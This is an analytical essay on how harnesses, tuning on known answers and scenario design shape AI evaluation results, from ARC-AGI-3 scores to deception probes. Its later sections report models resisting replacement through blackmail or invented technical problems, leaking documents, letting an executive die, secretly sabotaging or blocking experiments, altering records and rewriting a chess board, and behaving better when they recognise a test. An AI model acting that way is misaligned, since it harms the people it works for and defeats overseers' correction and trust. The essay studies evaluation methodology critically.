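By September 2026 the foundation was testing models with two harnesses. The standard harness carries forward whatever notes the model writes. The other, the Provider Adapter, uses memory features built by the model's developer. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, these features keep the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next and condense the history of a long game so that it still fits in the context window.

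ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's results on the semi-private games at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
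| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The headline scores were 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with one that preserved the model's earlier reasoning. Each is the best of six, so the comparison involves a little selection, but the gap at maximum effort is still 36 points. The harness mattered far more than the effort setting. The model did better at the lowest setting with its reasoning preserved than at the highest with the standard harness. Preserving the reasoning also made the maximum-effort run cheaper, at about $17,000 instead of $26,000, presumably because the model didn't have to work out the same things again at every step.

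ARC Prize reports a score with the standard harness because giving every company's model the same minimal connection to the games makes comparisons between models fairer. It also reports a score with the Provider Adapter to measure what a model can do with the features its developer intended it to use. ARC Prize still believes a future system with general intelligence should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions.

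The foundation's comparison with people complicates that position, because the people it tested had no notepads or code but could remember what they had just been thinking. A model that keeps only its written notes lacks some of that memory, so the Provider Adapter is arguably the closer match to the human test in this respect. With the adapter and at maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the typical successful player on 96 per cent of levels.

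### General features and tailored ones

Preserved reasoning looks like a general feature because it contains no information about the games. It could help with any long task, such as debugging a program, and OpenAI designed it for use outside the benchmark. At the other extreme, a harness that replays recorded moves is useless for any other task. The Duke harness is harder to classify. Searching a record with code is useful in many jobs, but the researchers developed their version on three ARC-AGI-3 games and may have chosen many of its details because they worked on those games.

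To tell whether a feature is tailored, we therefore need to know how its designers chose it and where else it works, as well as what it does. Researchers could test where else it works by running the harness unchanged on new games and unrelated long tasks. They could also run it with other companies' models, since a feature may suit the way one model behaves. A harness that helped in most of these tests would probably be general, even if its designers first developed it for ARC-AGI-3.

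The distinction can also shift over time. *ARC-AGI-3* gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which researchers first added to language models from outside and developers later built into the models. The foundation expects the best ideas from today's harnesses to be built in as well. If a leaderboard bans a technique when outsiders add it but accepts it once a company has built it in, its scores partly reflect who did the engineering.

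ARC Prize also tested GPT-6 Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which lets a model run its own code, and there the model did some of the tailoring itself. For a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. These programs were as specific to the game as anything a human designer might add, but the model worked out what it needed during the test. That counts in its favour if the aim is to measure how well a system adapts to something new. ARC Prize still treats such results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the people it tested had no tools.

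Neither the standard harness nor the Provider Adapter can rule out the model's own domain-specific overfitting. The public games had been available for months by September, so developers could have trained on imitations of them, as they may have done with the earlier puzzles. The foundation deliberately made the private games different from the public ones, which makes such overfitting harder. But outsiders can't tell from a score of 99.9 per cent how much of the skill came from such training, and they can't inspect the training data.

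Whether a feature is general or tailored hardly matters in tests for dangerous capabilities, where too little tuning is often the more serious mistake. A criminal using OpenAI's ordinary service could also preserve GPT-6 Astra's reasoning, so a danger estimate based only on the standard harness would be too low.

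## Safety methods tested where the right answer is already known

People who rely on a safety method often can't tell whether it has worked. Researchers hope, for example, to train future models to answer truthfully when no human can check the answers, and to catch a model lying when nobody already knows that it lied.

Researchers developing a safety method for questions beyond human ability have to try it on problems whose answers they know. Those answers can then guide every choice they make, including when to stop training, how heavily to weight a penalty and which of several techniques to publish. Oracle selection in ordinary machine learning creates the same problem, but it is easier to fix there. A hospital that doubts a scan classifier can pay a radiologist to label a few hundred scans. Nobody can provide labels for questions beyond human ability, so if the method's settings are wrong,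 users may never find out.

### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied a substitute for the problem of people supervising models more capable than themselves. In their experiments at OpenAI, a small language model took the place of the people:

1. They trained the small model on true labels for a task, then used it to label new examples, some of them wrongly.
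2. They trained a much larger model on these weak labels.
3. They trained another copy of the larger model on true labels, to see the best it could do.

Their measure of success is

gap recovered = (strong model with weak labels − weak model) / (strong model with true labels − weak model)

If the weak model scores 60 per cent, and the strong model scores 75 per cent when trained on the weak model's labels and 80 per cent when trained on true labels, the strong model has recovered three-quarters of the 20-point gap.

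Across 22 language tasks, the largest model recovered a median of about 25 per cent of the gap when trained on labels from the smallest. Burns and colleagues raised this to nearly 80 per cent by adding a "confidence loss", which pushes the strong model towards its own answers even when they contradict the weak labels. On the task of predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people would prefer, ordinary training usually recovered only about 10 per cent.

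When the gap between the two models was large, the strong model often improved at first and then began to copy the weak model's mistakes. Burns and colleagues tried stopping training when the strong model did best on the true labels. On the language tasks, this recovered about 15 points more of the gap than training to the end, and 10 points more than using the weak labels to decide when to stop. They call using the true labels this way "cheating" and write that such a rule "does not constitute a valid method". OpenAI's summary of the work still lists "optimal early stopping" among approaches that show "signs of life", though finding the optimal point requires the true labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives theoretical reasons for not training too long, but users still need a way to tell when to stop.

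True labels also entered less obviously, through the balancing of the datasets. Burns and colleagues turned every language task into yes-or-no questions. Wherever one answer made up more than 55 per cent of a dataset, they threw out examples until the two were equal, which requires the true labels. The confidence loss relies on this balance, because it treats the highest-scoring half of each batch as a yes. They report that treating half as a yes made little difference in most cases but helped significantly in a few, and they recommend estimating the proportion of yes answers from the weak labels when the data are uneven.

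Suppose someone ignored that advice and trained a monitor on a set of actions where one in 100 is harmful. With a batch size of 32, nearly three-quarters of the batches would contain no harmful actions, but the loss would still push the monitor towards calling 16 actions in every batch harmful.

The best technique also differed between tasks. The confidence loss worked best on the language tasks. Training a chain of intermediate models, each on the labels of the one before, worked better on chess puzzles, and training the model on the unlabelled conversations first worked better on the ChatGPT data. Someone without the true answers would not know which technique to use. Burns and colleagues say that no technique worked consistently in every setting, and they present all the techniques as proofs of concept.

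The researchers guarded against ordinary overfitting. They checked their results against the true labels many times during development, but they tuned the settings only on smaller models and eight of the datasets, and kept GPT-4 and most of the other datasets for the end. The improvement on GPT-4 is therefore unlikely to result from overfitting to a few datasets. But the held-out datasets also had equal numbers of each answer, so testing on them couldn't show whether the method needs that balance.

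The basic effect doesn't depend on using true labels to decide when to stop training. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, trained Llama 3 8B on labels from a much smaller model and used only those labels to decide when to stop. The larger model beat the smaller one on all 21 datasets where there was room for improvement. Training with the confidence loss did better than ordinary training on 16 of them, which is not enough to rule out chance. EleutherAI concludes that even when a model generalises as hoped, someone has to verify this with a signal more reliable than ordinary human labels.

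The effect can also reverse when the supervisor has to label unfamiliar material. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) had a model trained on ordinary photographs label corrupted ones. For 11 of 19 kinds of corruption, the strong model that learned from these labels did worse than its supervisor, which nobody would have noticed without the true labels. In *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) prove that, under their assumptions, training on weak labels leaves an error that no amount of data removes.

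### Labels that fit together

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, do without a supervisor. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), searches for a set of labels with a high value of

score = α × predictability − contradictions

The method measures predictability by hiding each label in turn, having a language model estimate its probability from all the others, and adding up the logarithms of these probabilities. Contradictions are pairs of labels that break a simple rule, such as that two different answers to one maths problem can't both be right. Without that rule, the search can end up labelling everything "true", which makes every label easy to predict. The search starts from about eight random labels and adds or changes labels one at a time. It keeps every change that raises the score and, especially early on, some that lower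 it.

Wen and colleagues compared ICM with contrast-consistent search (CCS), an older method that also needs no labels for training. CCS looks for a direction in a model's internal numbers along which a statement and its opposite get opposite scores. These are the accuracies in per cent:

| Task | ICM | Training on supplied labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge solutions to school maths problems | 77.0 | 78.1 (true labels) | 67.0 |
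| Recognise common misconceptions | 90.9 | 92.0 (true labels) | 63.0 |
| Choose the more helpful and harmless answer | 68.0 | 65.5 (crowd workers' labels) | 53.0 |

Wen and colleagues set ICM's α to 50 and lowered it to 20 or 30 if the search was too slow, without looking at accuracy. A user who doesn't know the answers could do the same. They gave CCS more help than ICM in their comparison. CCS can't tell which end of its direction means "true", and its accuracy depends heavily on which layer of the model it reads. They reported its result for the best layer and the better end, which can't be chosen without true labels, and ICM still scored 10 to 28 points higher.

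ICM can find a concept only if it already stands out in the model. Wen and colleagues designed an impossible task by arbitrarily defining the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, and ICM did no better than guessing. It would be more worrying if some concept other than truth stood out more, because the labels could then fit together very well and still be wrong.

### Harder datasets for unsupervised methods

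Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that standard datasets hide this danger. In these datasets, nothing stands out to the model more than whether a statement is true, about half the training examples are true and half false, and every question has a definite answer. Real problems beyond human ability may have none of these properties, so Canavan and colleagues built datasets that each lacked one of them and used these to test CCS and several other methods that use either no labels or only labels from an easier task.

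The researchers gave the model two solutions to a school maths problem, one right and one wrong. As a distraction, they added a line saying that a professor favoured one of the answers, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Changing the punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing the tense by less than 2. The researchers also used statements from a political fact-checking website and asked whether each one was factually correct. The labels from nearly every method matched the statements' political leaning better than their correctness.

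Imbalanced training data did less consistent harm. CCS performed significantly worse when trained only on correct maths solutions, but when trained only on incorrect ones it performed as well as or better than it did with balanced data, which surprised Canavan and colleagues.

For questions without a definite answer, they mixed the maths solutions with political opinions, for instance about the right to bear arms. A good method would give correct solutions very high scores, incorrect ones very low scores and opinions something in between. Canavan and colleagues calculated

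relative confidence = ½ × variance of the maths scores / variance of the mixed scores

where the mixture gives equal weight to both kinds of statement. The result is close to 100 per cent if only the maths scores vary, and 50 per cent if the two sets of scores look the same. Every method scored below 60 per cent, including some that were good at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. If the maths and political scores had the same average, a figure of 60 per cent would mean that the political scores had two-thirds of the maths scores' variance. Some methods had different averages for the two, because they had simply learned to tell maths from politics. Canavan and colleagues concede that the mixture is unrealistic and made this more likely.

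Like the researchers they criticise, Canavan and colleagues used labels to choose settings. Their probes, small classifiers that take a model's internal numbers as input, all used the layer where CCS had done best on the unmodified maths problems. For methods that can't tell which end of a direction means "true", they picked the end that gave the better result. This can only make a method look better, because it prevents any method from doing worse than guessing. A user who picked the wrong end would accept falsehoods and reject truths, so the failures they found are real and could be worse in practice. The choice of layer is harder to interpret, because a layer that suits CCS on maths problems may not suit another probe on political statements. This could account for part of the drop.

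Instead of ICM, they tested a method that takes less compute and had been about as accurate in earlier work. It puts the model's own earlier labels into its prompt. Their results are therefore only indirect evidence against ICM, and they did not test weak-to-strong training. But the results do weaken the case for trusting any of these methods based on their performance on the standard datasets. Someone who used one to look for illegal behaviour that humans would miss would have no labels to show that it was tracking something else.

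### Side-effect penalties in grid worlds

Krakovna and colleagues wanted agents to avoid side effects without anyone designing the reward by trial and error. Their penalty has a weight, like the one for the robot in the hallway, and depends on how far the agent has moved the world from some baseline. A designer therefore has to choose the weight, the baseline and a measure of distance. Their preferred measure, relative reachability, is

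distance = average over all states s of max(R(baseline, s) − R(now, s), 0)

where R measures how easily the agent can get from one state of the world to another. An agent that breaks a vase can no longer reach any state in which the vase is whole, so the distance grows.

Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 for each penalty in each small grid world and kept the one that performed best. They measured performance with a function that represented the designer's true preferences, including whether the agent had done damage. The agent never saw that function, but the researchers used it to choose the agent's weight. They could not choose a weight this way in a room full of unlisted objects, because no such function would exist.

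This makes the failures in their study more informative than the successes. In one world, the agent has to push a box out of its way, and the short route wedges the box in a corner. A simpler penalty, based only on how hard it is to return to the baseline, failed with every baseline, even at its best weight. The agent can't undo the push on either route, so both routes get the maximum penalty, and no weight would make the short one look worse. Relative reachability succeeded in the same world, which shows that a suitable weight exists for that world, but not that a user could find one for another.

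The choice of baseline rests more on reasoning. Krakovna and colleagues built grid worlds to expose particular faults. When the baseline was the starting state, agents took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it, because that would have been an irreversible change. When the baseline was what would have happened if the agent had never acted, some agents rescued a vase from a belt, collected the reward and put it back to be broken. Comparing each action with doing nothing for that one step avoided both faults.

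The reason each baseline leads to its fault is easy to follow and doesn't depend on the grid. But the worlds test only for faults that someone had already thought of. Krakovna and colleagues describe a case where the one-step baseline fails. If a car on a winding road will crash whenever the driver does nothing, the driver isn't penalized for spilling coffee, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. A designer could make "keep following the road" the baseline, but that requires knowing something about driving.

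*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) replaced reachable states with randomly generated goals. Its method, attainable utility preservation, penalises an action by how much it changes the agent's ability to achieve those goals, compared with doing nothing. The method also divides the penalty by the agent's total ability to achieve them. In worlds where reaching the task's goal ends the episode, the agent therefore earns 1 − λ for finishing, where λ is the penalty's weight. It never finishes if λ is above 1, so a designer knows the upper limit for λ without running any tests.

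They suggest lowering the weight until the agent does its task effectively. A user can follow that rule without a list of side effects, because they can see whether the task gets done. The rule would lead to the detour in the invented hallway, but not in the storeroom, where no weight works.

### Larger environments

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a much larger test, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earns points for building or removing some patterns. Damage to green patterns doesn't affect its reward but counts as a side effect. The paper concluded that relative reachability and attainable utility preservation both needed more research before anyone could use them in large, changing environments.

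In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli then adapted attainable utility preservation to the game, using a single automatically generated goal. They tuned their settings on one task and used them on all four. The table compares their agent with one that used the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects, as a share of the unpenalised agent's | Reward |
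|---|---|---|
| Build patterns (the task used for tuning) | 28% | higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove patterns | about 75% | about the same |

The penalty helped most on the task used for tuning, as expected if the settings suited that task. But it reduced side effects on every task, so some of the benefit carried over. The result with randomly appearing cells is less independent than it looks, because those agents spent their first two million training steps on the easier task.

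Turner and colleagues tested the agents in the same environments where they had trained, using only eight per run. In a separate experiment on the tuning task, side effects tended to rise with the number of environments, though the worst version of the method still beat the unpenalised agent even when every episode took place in a new environment. The default settings left just over half of the unpenalised agent's side effects in that experiment, so the 28 per cent in the table may make the method look better than it is. At five times the default weight the agents became more cautious, and at higher weights they stopped moving.

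A cruder penalty for any change from the starting state led to fewer side effects on two of the tasks but somewhat reduced the reward. When new cells appeared at random, agents with this penalty usually earned no reward. Krakovna and colleagues' objection to the starting-state baseline, which they developed in tiny grid worlds, therefore also held in a much larger one. The safe range of weights is less likely to carry over as well.

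*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed weight with one that the system adjusts as it runs, which could remove the need to tune λ beforehand. It also offers a formal guarantee on how often violations occur. Presumably someone still has to define a violation, and the guarantee would not cover the unlisted objects that these penalties were supposed to protect.

### Probes for deception

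A deception probe reads a model's internal activations while the model writes, and gives a high score when they resemble those recorded during known deception. Its developer has to choose which layer to read, what score should raise an alarm, and which examples to train and test on. The developer can use labelled examples of deception to guide all of these choices.

The choice of layer can matter a lot, as it did for CCS. EleutherAI mostly read the middle layer of its model and found no layer that was clearly better, but its probes did poorly on many datasets. A developer who picks the layer that best separates lies from honest answers in one scenario assumes that real lies will be detectable at the same layer.

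One experiment by Canavan and colleagues comes close to testing a deception probe. They gave their methods sequences of ten computer commands, some of which secretly downloaded and ran a harmless substitute for malware. They measured the chance that a method would rate a malicious sequence as more suspicious than a safe one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. When at least 99 per cent of the training sequences were safe, the only method to score above 0.75 was a probe trained on simple statements about which of two numbers is larger. It scored 0.87 with a large Llama model but only 0.67 with a smaller one.

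That measure doesn't require an alarm threshold, but anyone using the probe would need one. Suppose the scores for safe and malicious sequences follow bell curves of equal width, and the probe gets 0.87 on the measure. The table shows what would happen with 10,000 sequences, of which 100 are malicious.

| Share of safe sequences that raise an alarm | Malicious sequences caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
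| 1% | 23 | 99 |
| 10% | 62 | 990 |

A user could set the probe's threshold from ordinary activity, by deciding how many false alarms to accept. To measure how many attacks the probe catches, the user would need a collection of real attacks. A developer who chooses the threshold on the test cases and then reports the share of attacks caught has used information that the user lacks.

The way researchers collect test cases can also make detection easier. Canavan and colleagues took their commands from an earlier study in which GPT-4o mini either did a task honestly or tried to run the fake malware. They kept only attacks that succeeded on the tenth command. They report that 58 per cent of the safe sequences contained at least one command written by a weaker model, while none of the malicious ones did. A detector could therefore have gained some of its accuracy by recognising which model wrote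 the commands.

Labels for deception are harder to obtain than labels for truth. Burns and colleagues follow earlier work in defining honesty as reporting what the model believes, whether or not the belief is true. A model that believes a common misconception and repeats it is wrong but not deceptive. A model that tries to mislead but happens to say something true is deceptive, and a label based on the facts would miss this. So a labeller has to know what the model believed, which is what the probe is supposed to reveal.

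Researchers can avoid this by telling a model to deceive, as in the malware study. They then know what they asked for and can check what the model did, but a model that deceives on instruction may differ internally from one that deceives for its own reasons. Canavan and colleagues did not study models that might deliberately interfere with the method. They recommend building test data around the difficulties of the intended use, but warn that a real task may bring unforeseen ones. Following this advice should improve the tests, but it doesn't give researchers a way to label deception they didn't arrange.

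### The case for starting with known answers

Developers can fairly reply that they have to start with problems whose answers are known. Burns and colleagues argue that most earlier work either tackled the supervision of superhuman models with theory and toy problems, or studied people supervising today's models and so left out the main difficulty. Their own experiments allow quick progress that anyone can measure. Krakovna and colleagues defend their grid worlds because the same behaviour would be hard to isolate in a complex environment. The criticism also depends on known answers, since Canavan and colleagues needed labels for both political leaning and correctness to discover that the methods followed leaning.

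If developers use the known answers only to measure the final result, a success shows that the whole procedure, including the choice of settings, works on tasks like those in the test. If they also use the answers to choose settings, a success shows only that good settings exist, as with any oracle score.

Neither kind of success shows that the method will work where nobody knows the answer. Burns and colleagues give two reasons why their results may be too optimistic. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, so they may copy human mistakes more readily than GPT-4 copied the mistakes of a small model. GPT-4's training data also probably included human answers to similar questions, but nobody will have written down the answers to questions beyond human ability.

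Burns and colleagues tested whether a strong model can outperform a weak supervisor only if it has already seen similar answers in training. They used an image model that had learned from pictures without any labels, and trained it on ImageNet with labels from AlexNet, the 2012 classifier, which were 56.6 per cent accurate. The stronger model reached 64.2 per cent accuracy with AlexNet's labels and 74.9 per cent with the true ones, so it recovered about 42 per cent of the gap between AlexNet's accuracy and its own best result. This is evidence that, at least for photographs, a strong model does not need to have seen such answers before. It is harder to test whether the method would still work on future models that may learn to imitate people, because the models in these experiments had not learned to imitate their supervisors in that way.

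## Claims about model behaviour that depend on the scenario and the scoring

Researchers who test a model's behaviour have to write the situation it faces, choose its instructions and decide which responses count as misconduct. Each choice can raise or lower the measured rate of misconduct, and researchers who see the rate as they work can keep revising these choices until it looks alarming or reassuring.

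### Scenarios refined until models misbehaved

In 2025, Anthropic published a study of what it called agentic misalignment, in which a model working as an agent harms the company that deployed it. The study tested 16 models from several developers, each playing an assistant with access to a fictional company's email. In some versions, the emails revealed that the company was about to replace the model, or that the company's plans now conflicted with a goal in the model's instructions. The emails also gave the model a chance to protect itself or its goal through misconduct that nobody had told it to commit, such as blackmailing an executive or leaking documents to a competitor.

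Anthropic discloses that its researchers repeatedly revised the prompts for these scenarios to make two of its own models, Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4, more likely to misbehave. They also closed off harmless alternatives, for instance by implying that honest persuasion had already failed. Llama 4 Maverick never resorted to blackmail with the main prompt, but did so in 12 per cent of runs after a small addition to the prompt.

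The table shows how often five of the models misbehaved, out of 100 runs each.

| Model | Blackmail: replacement and goal conflict | Blackmail: replacement only | Leaking documents: goal conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% | 17% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | 0% | 76% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 44% |

GPT-4.1 would have seemed safe to a researcher who ran only the second test, and among the most dangerous models to one who ran only the third. The comparison is also unfair to the Claude models, because the researchers did not look for scenarios in which other companies' models were especially likely to misbehave.

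The tuning can't explain all of the results, because the researchers had not refined the prompts against the other 14 models, and 10 of those blackmailed the executive in more than half of their runs. When the researchers removed both the threat and the goal conflict, no model attempted blackmail, and only one model leaked anything, in a single run. This is good evidence that the threat and the conflict caused the misconduct in these scenarios, but it doesn't show how often models would misbehave in situations that weren't designed to elicit misconduct.

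### The comparison with ape language research

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at AISI criticise research on "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people did not intend. They compare it to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The ape researchers relied on impressive anecdotes, such as the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan. The excitement ended after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange with his chimpanzee, Nim, and discovered that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs.

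Summerfield and colleagues think that research on scheming also depends too much on anecdotes. In one of the best known, GPT-4 hired a worker through a website and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep programs out. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested the website and did the browsing for the model. The prompts aren't public, so nobody else can check whether they contained hints.

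Many studies also lack a proper control. They compare a model's behaviour with perfect behaviour, although any model makes some mistakes without meaning harm. One study of cheating at chess, for example, defined hacks to include unexpected moves, because the model might be trying to confuse its opponent. An ordinary bad move would also fit that definition. Summerfield and colleagues accept the study's main result for OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the board in 74 per cent of games.

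Their third complaint is that researchers have no clear theory of what would count as scheming. If a prompt contains two conflicting goals, a model that pursues the wrong one may just be following instructions badly. Summerfield and colleagues suggest comparing such cases with a harmless one, in which someone tells a model to recommend one dessert and then mentions that another is better. They regard many of the published experiments as formally equivalent to this case, in which nobody would see a threat to humanity if the model wavered between the two desserts.

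Critics object to the blackmail study mainly because its scenario ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure. Their complaints about anecdotes and missing controls apply less to this study, which used 100 runs per test and included controls. But the controls removed the threat and the goal conflict, so they can't show the influence of any wording that stayed in both versions of the scenario.

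### An existence proof and more realistic versions

Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, has defended the study by arguing that it was meant to be a deliberate search. He agrees that the scenarios are unrealistic, but says the aim was an existence proof that a model trained to be helpful, honest and harmless will sometimes blackmail a person without being told to. Anthropic trains its models not to behave like this even in contrived situations, so a single failure shows that the training has gaps. He describes the study as an early step towards finding the most realistic situations in which models misbehave.

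The blogger nostalgebraist replied that the bigger problem was that nothing connected the scenario to any real harm. Anyone who claims that a test reveals a danger should be able to name a real situation, explain why it would give the model similar input, and show that the same response would do damage there. The original scenario was so peculiar that nostalgebraist couldn't work out what real situation it corresponded to.

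Nostalgebraist wrote three more realistic versions of Anthropic's scenario, in which a company was switching a product feature from Claude Opus 4 to an OpenAI model. The staff behaved more professionally and the switch was less rushed. Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in only one of 30 runs, but it accepted the switch in only about half. In the others it tried to prevent the switch, for example by telling other employees about an executive's affair or inventing technical problems. Nostalgebraist found this more alarming than Anthropic's results, because a model might really receive messages like these.

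The system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives a model, had asked the model to consider what its situation meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. When nostalgebraist deleted that passage from one of the new versions, Claude Opus 4 stopped resisting and, in all ten runs, either did nothing or tried to help the change succeed. If it had still been resisting half the time, ten runs without resistance would happen about once in a thousand attempts, so the passage probably mattered a great deal. But deleting it from Anthropic's original scenario did not stop the blackmail.

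The passage looks harmless, and a company could easily write something similar, so the misconduct is worth knowing about. But from the first 30 runs alone, a reader might have concluded that Claude Opus 4 resists a routine change of supplier about half the time. The later runs suggest that it resists when its instructions also direct its attention to its own future. Hubinger's claim holds under both results because it requires only one genuine case, but the two results would lead to very different estimates of how often the model resists being replaced.

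### Near-zero scores in 2026

In 2026, independent researchers reran Anthropic's scenarios on 22 models from nine developers. Five of the newer models (OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6) attempted blackmail in 0 to 1 per cent of runs, even when their instructions said that no human would review their actions. The scenario could still elicit blackmail from other models, since DeepSeek V3.2 attempted it in 94 per cent of runs.

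The researchers also tested ten of the models in two other Anthropic scenarios, one where the model could leak confidential documents and one where it could cancel an emergency call and let an executive die.

| Model | Blackmail | Leaking documents | Letting the executive die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0% | 49% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 28% | 78% | 85% |
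| DeepSeek V3.2 | 94% | 98% | 100% |

Qwen 2.5 7B would have passed a safety test that consisted only of the blackmail scenario, because its blackmail rate was zero. Blackmail is much harder than leaking a document, and the researchers had attributed the zero rate to the model's inability to plan blackmail coherently.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed all three tests, but the tests were no longer new. Anthropic had released the code in 2025, so developers could have prepared their models for similar situations. Newer models may also recognise the scenarios as tests, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did in the blackmail scenario. There is some evidence that this affects their behaviour. In the 2025 study, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to decide, before acting, whether it was in a test. The model attempted blackmail in 55.1 per cent of runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of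 runs in which it stated that it was in a test.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, a follow-up by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), mentions a more direct experiment. When researchers suppressed the internal signals that Claude Sonnet 4.5 produces when it recognises a test, its blackmail rate rose from 0 to about 7 per cent. This suggests that the model had scored perfectly partly because it recognised the test. But 7 per cent is far below the rates of most models in 2025, so much of the improvement is probably real.

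Lynch and colleagues mainly looked for new kinds of misconduct, and some models that had scored near zero in the old scenarios did badly in the new ones. In a scenario about a founder closing a company, GPT-5.5 altered company records in ways that could hide evidence against him in 13 of 20 runs. In another, an AI company was running an experiment that might harm a model's welfare. Claude Sonnet 4.6 blocked or changed the experiment without permission in 11 of 20 runs, although it told the staff what it had done.

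These results also depend on how the researchers refined the scenario. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs, while ten of the other models never did so in 200 combined runs. Lynch and colleagues warn against treating this as a ranking, because they had refined the scenario mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. But Claude Opus 4.5 was one of the ten models that never secretly sabotaged the experiment, so refining a scenario against a model doesn't guarantee a bad result for that model.

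Later changes to a scenario can also make a model look better. Lynch and colleagues' main example of an agent trying to get confidential safety results out of a company came from Claude Opus 4.5. But when they counted how often each model sent such information outside without permission, Claude Opus 4.5 did so in none of 20 runs. They attribute this partly to changes in the scenario, because the model had done so more often in earlier versions where a human colleague played a more active part.

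### Questions with and without answer options

Developers also measure safety with standard benchmarks, where a change in how the question is put can make a model look safer. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and through three kinds of harness, and analysed 60,112 scored answers. In a separate experiment, Gringras gave five models 220 questions in two formats, once with a list of possible answers and once as open questions. These are the average scores on four of the benchmarks in that experiment:

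| Benchmark | What a high score means | Multiple choice | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | resists pressure to agree with the user | 33.7% | 53.3% |
| TruthfulQA | avoids common misconceptions | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| BBQ | avoids social stereotypes | 94.3% | 99.2% |
| MMLU | knows academic subjects | 85.4% | 76.2% |

The open format raised scores on the three safety benchmarks by about 5 to 20 points. It lowered the score on MMLU, which Gringras included for comparison, so open questions were not easier in general.

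The format also changed which model came first. On the sycophancy questions, GPT-5.2 beat Claude Opus 4.6 by 57.1 to 42.1 per cent in the multiple-choice format and lost by 75.0 to 60.0 per cent in the open format. Either company could truthfully have advertised its model as the less sycophantic. There were only 70 sycophancy questions, so chance may have affected the size of both leads. Even so, Hardt's argument that benchmark rankings carry over to new data offers little reassurance here, because the order changed on the same questions.

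The two formats were scored differently, so these gaps don't show that the models behave better when they can't see the options. A program recorded the chosen letter in the multiple-choice format, while another language model judged the open answers, possibly more leniently. Gringras therefore attributes the gaps to the whole measuring procedure rather than to a change in the models' underlying safety.

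A harness can change the format without the evaluator noticing. One of the three harnesses, map-reduce, splits a question into parts, has the model answer each separately, and combines the answers. It lowered the average safety score by 7.3 points. Gringras found that the separate parts almost never included the answer options. On 200 questions from two benchmarks, putting the options back recovered 40 to 91 per cent of the loss for four models and none for a fifth. So for most of the models, the missing options probably caused part of the apparent loss of safety.

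Map-reduce moved the average sycophancy score by only 0.4 points, but Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by 16.8 points and Llama 4's rose by 18.8. A company that relied on the average would learn almost nothing about the model it planned to use.

### Keyword scorers and model judges

One of the four benchmarks tests whether models refuse dangerous requests and answer harmless ones that sound dangerous. It has 375 harmless requests and 125 dangerous ones, so a model that never refused anything would score 75 per cent, and a model's score can rise even if it refuses fewer dangerous requests. The six models averaged 74.5 per cent when they answered directly. With map-reduce, the average rose by 8.4 points, but the share of dangerous requests that Llama 4 refused fell from 94.4 to 83.2 per cent.

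An earlier version of Gringras's paper scored these answers with a program that searched for typical refusal phrases. The later version used a language model as the judge, as the original plan required. The two scorers agreed poorly, with a kappa of 0.35, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The keyword scorer would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of the paper's five exploratory findings. It could wrongly score a long passage of reasoning as partial compliance. In another part of the study, a bug in the program that read the answers produced a false gap of 48 points on factual questions. Gringras found the bug by comparing the raw answers with their scores.

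Using a language model as the judge reduces some of these errors but introduces others. When a different language model rescored 50 answers from the refusal benchmark, its agreement with the original scores was only 0.49 (kappa), compared with above 0.9 on the multiple-choice questions about stereotypes and misconceptions.

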